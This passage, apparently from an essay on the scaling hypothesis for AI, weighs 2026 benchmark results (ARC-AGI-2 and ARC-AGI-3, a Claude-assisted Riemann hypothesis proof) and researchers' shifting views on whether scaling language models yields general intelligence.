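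Part of the rise from almost nothing to 81 per cent in nine months could come from models solving the same levels more efficiently, rather than from a new ability, because the scoring magnifies gains in efficiency. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. A model that solves a level with five times as many actions as the person scores 4 per cent. If it later needs only 10 per cent more actions than the person, it scores 83 per cent.

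Some of the low scores also came from how the organisers ran the models. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise it when it grew too long. As with GPT-3's handwritten prompts, a poor score did not mean that the model lacked the ability.

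nostalgebraist may therefore have been right about much of the mechanism. But he had also doubted that models were becoming more intelligent fast enough for it to matter, and by 2026 they were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. It makes little practical difference whether a model gained a new ability or became reliable enough to use an old one through a very long argument.

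### Could scaled-up language models become intelligent machines?

In 2020 LeCun compared scaling language models to trying to reach the moon by building aeroplanes that fly higher. He didn't say what a language model would have to do to prove him wrong. The most demanding tests available are problems whose answers could not have been in the training text.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread along the number line, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. The next day, two independent groups announced that they had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by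 AI*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked it on his own computer, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*.

Claude did this with Alpöge, who began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge credited Claude with the crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

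Two months earlier, OpenAI's models had produced a solution to a version of another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only recombine text they have seen.

The proofs of 2026 may be weaker evidence of general intelligence than their difficulty suggests, though. In mathematics, a developer can train a model on millions of problems and have a computer check the answers, which is much harder for running a business or treating a patient. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton expects other tasks to lag further behind mathematics the harder it is to verify good work. Hilton considers a delay of two to five years or more quite plausible, partly because developers may need to collect expensive feedback from long projects.

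Chollet's puzzles test a different kind of generality, since they require little knowledge. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the original set in July 2026 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The team Fields Model won that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25 per cent. FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) notes that the team's system worked without internet access and used open-source AI. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

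ARC Prize, the organisation that runs these tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6 Astra's result seems close to this, but the score counts only moves in the game, not how much reasoning the model does between moves or how much it learned in training. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence takes earlier experience into account, and a model that has processed a large part of the internet has had far more of it than any human player.

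Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on similar games, though the test couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Chollet had warned of this in 2019, when he wrote that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more training data.

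The view that language needs experience of the world is also somewhat less convincing now as an argument about what machines can do. Bisk and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from text alone. Leading models now process images and operate computers as well as read text, so their success can't show that this prediction was wrong. In robotics, the view still has many supporters. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes much the same case as Bisk and colleagues. Of the researchers who answered its questions on the subject, 75 per cent thought having a body was important for the future of AI research. Only 31 per cent of those surveyed chose to answer these questions, and they were probably the ones most interested in robots.

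### Why the later results don't isolate scale

Developers kept making models larger and the models kept improving, which supporters of the strong scaling hypothesis can cite as evidence. But developers were also changing several other things, some of which had large effects.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much easier than those in MATH, PaLM scored about 40 points higher when it wrote out its working, and another 4 points higher with a calculator. Neither change required a larger model. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its full reasoning between requests. The same change raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent. A reader who compared one model's higher score with the other's lower score could mistake the effect of the software for a difference in intelligence.

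The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that developers report them, but rejects software designed for the benchmark. This is a reasonable rule for judging what a system can do, but it does not show how much scale contributed, because a general setting can still be a new invention.

Parameter count also turned out to be a poor measure of scale. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU, because DeepMind trained it on much more text. A 2021 prediction that progress depended on ever larger networks would have been partly wrong, and less accurate than a prediction that it depended on compute and data.

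Scale and technique can also depend on each other. When Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, they found that it helped only very large models, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Such a gain can't be clearly divided between scale and technique, since neither would have produced it alone.

A cleaner test would give models of several sizes the same training and tools. Developers seldom publish such comparisons for their best models, and Steinhardt could not establish how much mathematics GPT-4 had seen in training. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has recently published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. These figures may help because base models have been through pretraining only, so the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning are excluded. But perplexity measures prediction,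 and nobody has a formula for calculating from it whether a model can prove a theorem.

### Were the additions "existing methods"?

Whether the strong scaling hypothesis has succeeded so far depends on how one classifies the changes that developers made.

| Addition | What it does | State of the method at the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Trains a model on instructions and good replies | In use; OpenAI sold access to such models |
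| Reinforcement learning | Rewards a model for good results | Well established in games, and in early use with language models |
| Reasoning at answer time | Lets a model write out long working before it answers | Early experiments |
| Tools | Let a model search, calculate or run programs | Early experiments |
| Images | Give a model pictures as well as text | In use, mostly in separate models |

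Images easily count as the varied data that the strong hypothesis requires, and reinforcement learning fits too if a model's own attempts count as data. A supporter can therefore argue that researchers already had the main ingredients and only needed to combine them on a larger scale.

The GPT-3 paper suggested adding human judgements, reinforcement learning and images to pure scaling. Developers later added all three, so the paper's advice has held up well. This doesn't prove that prediction alone would have failed, because no leading company kept relying on it long enough to find out.

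Nostalgebraist's view that researchers needed a better way to draw on the knowledge stored in transformers has also held up. Instruction tuning and long reasoning are good candidates for that better way. He was wrong about how useful these models would become, but he identified the problem that developers went on to solve.

LeCun said that reaching the goal would take a completely different approach, yet the leading systems still begin by learning to predict text. Their success doesn't refute his literal words about scaling up language models, because they also use reinforcement learning and tools. But if those additions are enough to make an approach completely different, few supporters of scaling would have disagreed with him.

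Bender and Koller's argument about meaning has held up better because they worded it to exclude models that learn from labelled examples or from text paired with images. That exclusion covers nearly every system in this section, so the argument now has little bearing on what developers build.

The progress since 2024 can also be counted partly in favour of the weak scaling hypothesis, which held that AGI would need algorithms still to be invented. ARC Prize (2025) ranked the arrival of reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models. Whether the progress is credited to discovery or to scaling depends on whether one accepts that ranking or sees these systems as reinforcement learning applied to a large transformer.

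### Opinion since 2025

In the AAAI study, the largest recent survey, 76 per cent of those who answered the question thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 participants, most of them academics, but they could skip topics, so fewer may have answered this question.

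The survey question covered all current approaches to AI, so a respondent who said no was rejecting more than text prediction. Even so, reports of the survey often describe the result as a verdict on language models. The finding resembles the low support for scaling among NLP researchers in 2022, but the respondents and questions differed, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether opinion had changed. The AAAI study finished in spring 2025, well before the proofs and puzzle results of 2026.

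Sutton and LeCun, whose early views helped shape the debate, still held their long-standing positions in 2025. In September, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions, and that he did not consider them a good starting point. LeCun left Meta at the end of the year to found a company that would build models of how the physical world behaves.

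Sutskever had been one of OpenAI's strongest believers in scaling. But in November 2025, when he was running his own company, he told Patel that an age of scaling had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He expected more scale to help but not to transform what models could do.

Amodei remained the most confident of the four. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he wrote that AI might be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continued. He based this on the steady gains from adding compute and training tasks, a broader method than predicting text. He runs Anthropic, which needs investors to believe that larger models are worth paying for.

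All four statements were made by the start of 2026, before Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and before any model had scored 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of these people may have changed their minds since.

The organisers of the ARC tests wrote in December 2025 that AGI would still need new ideas. A year later, with ARC-AGI-2 nearly solved, they were preparing a fourth test for early 2027. They intend it to measure whether a system can invent an idea that nobody has had.
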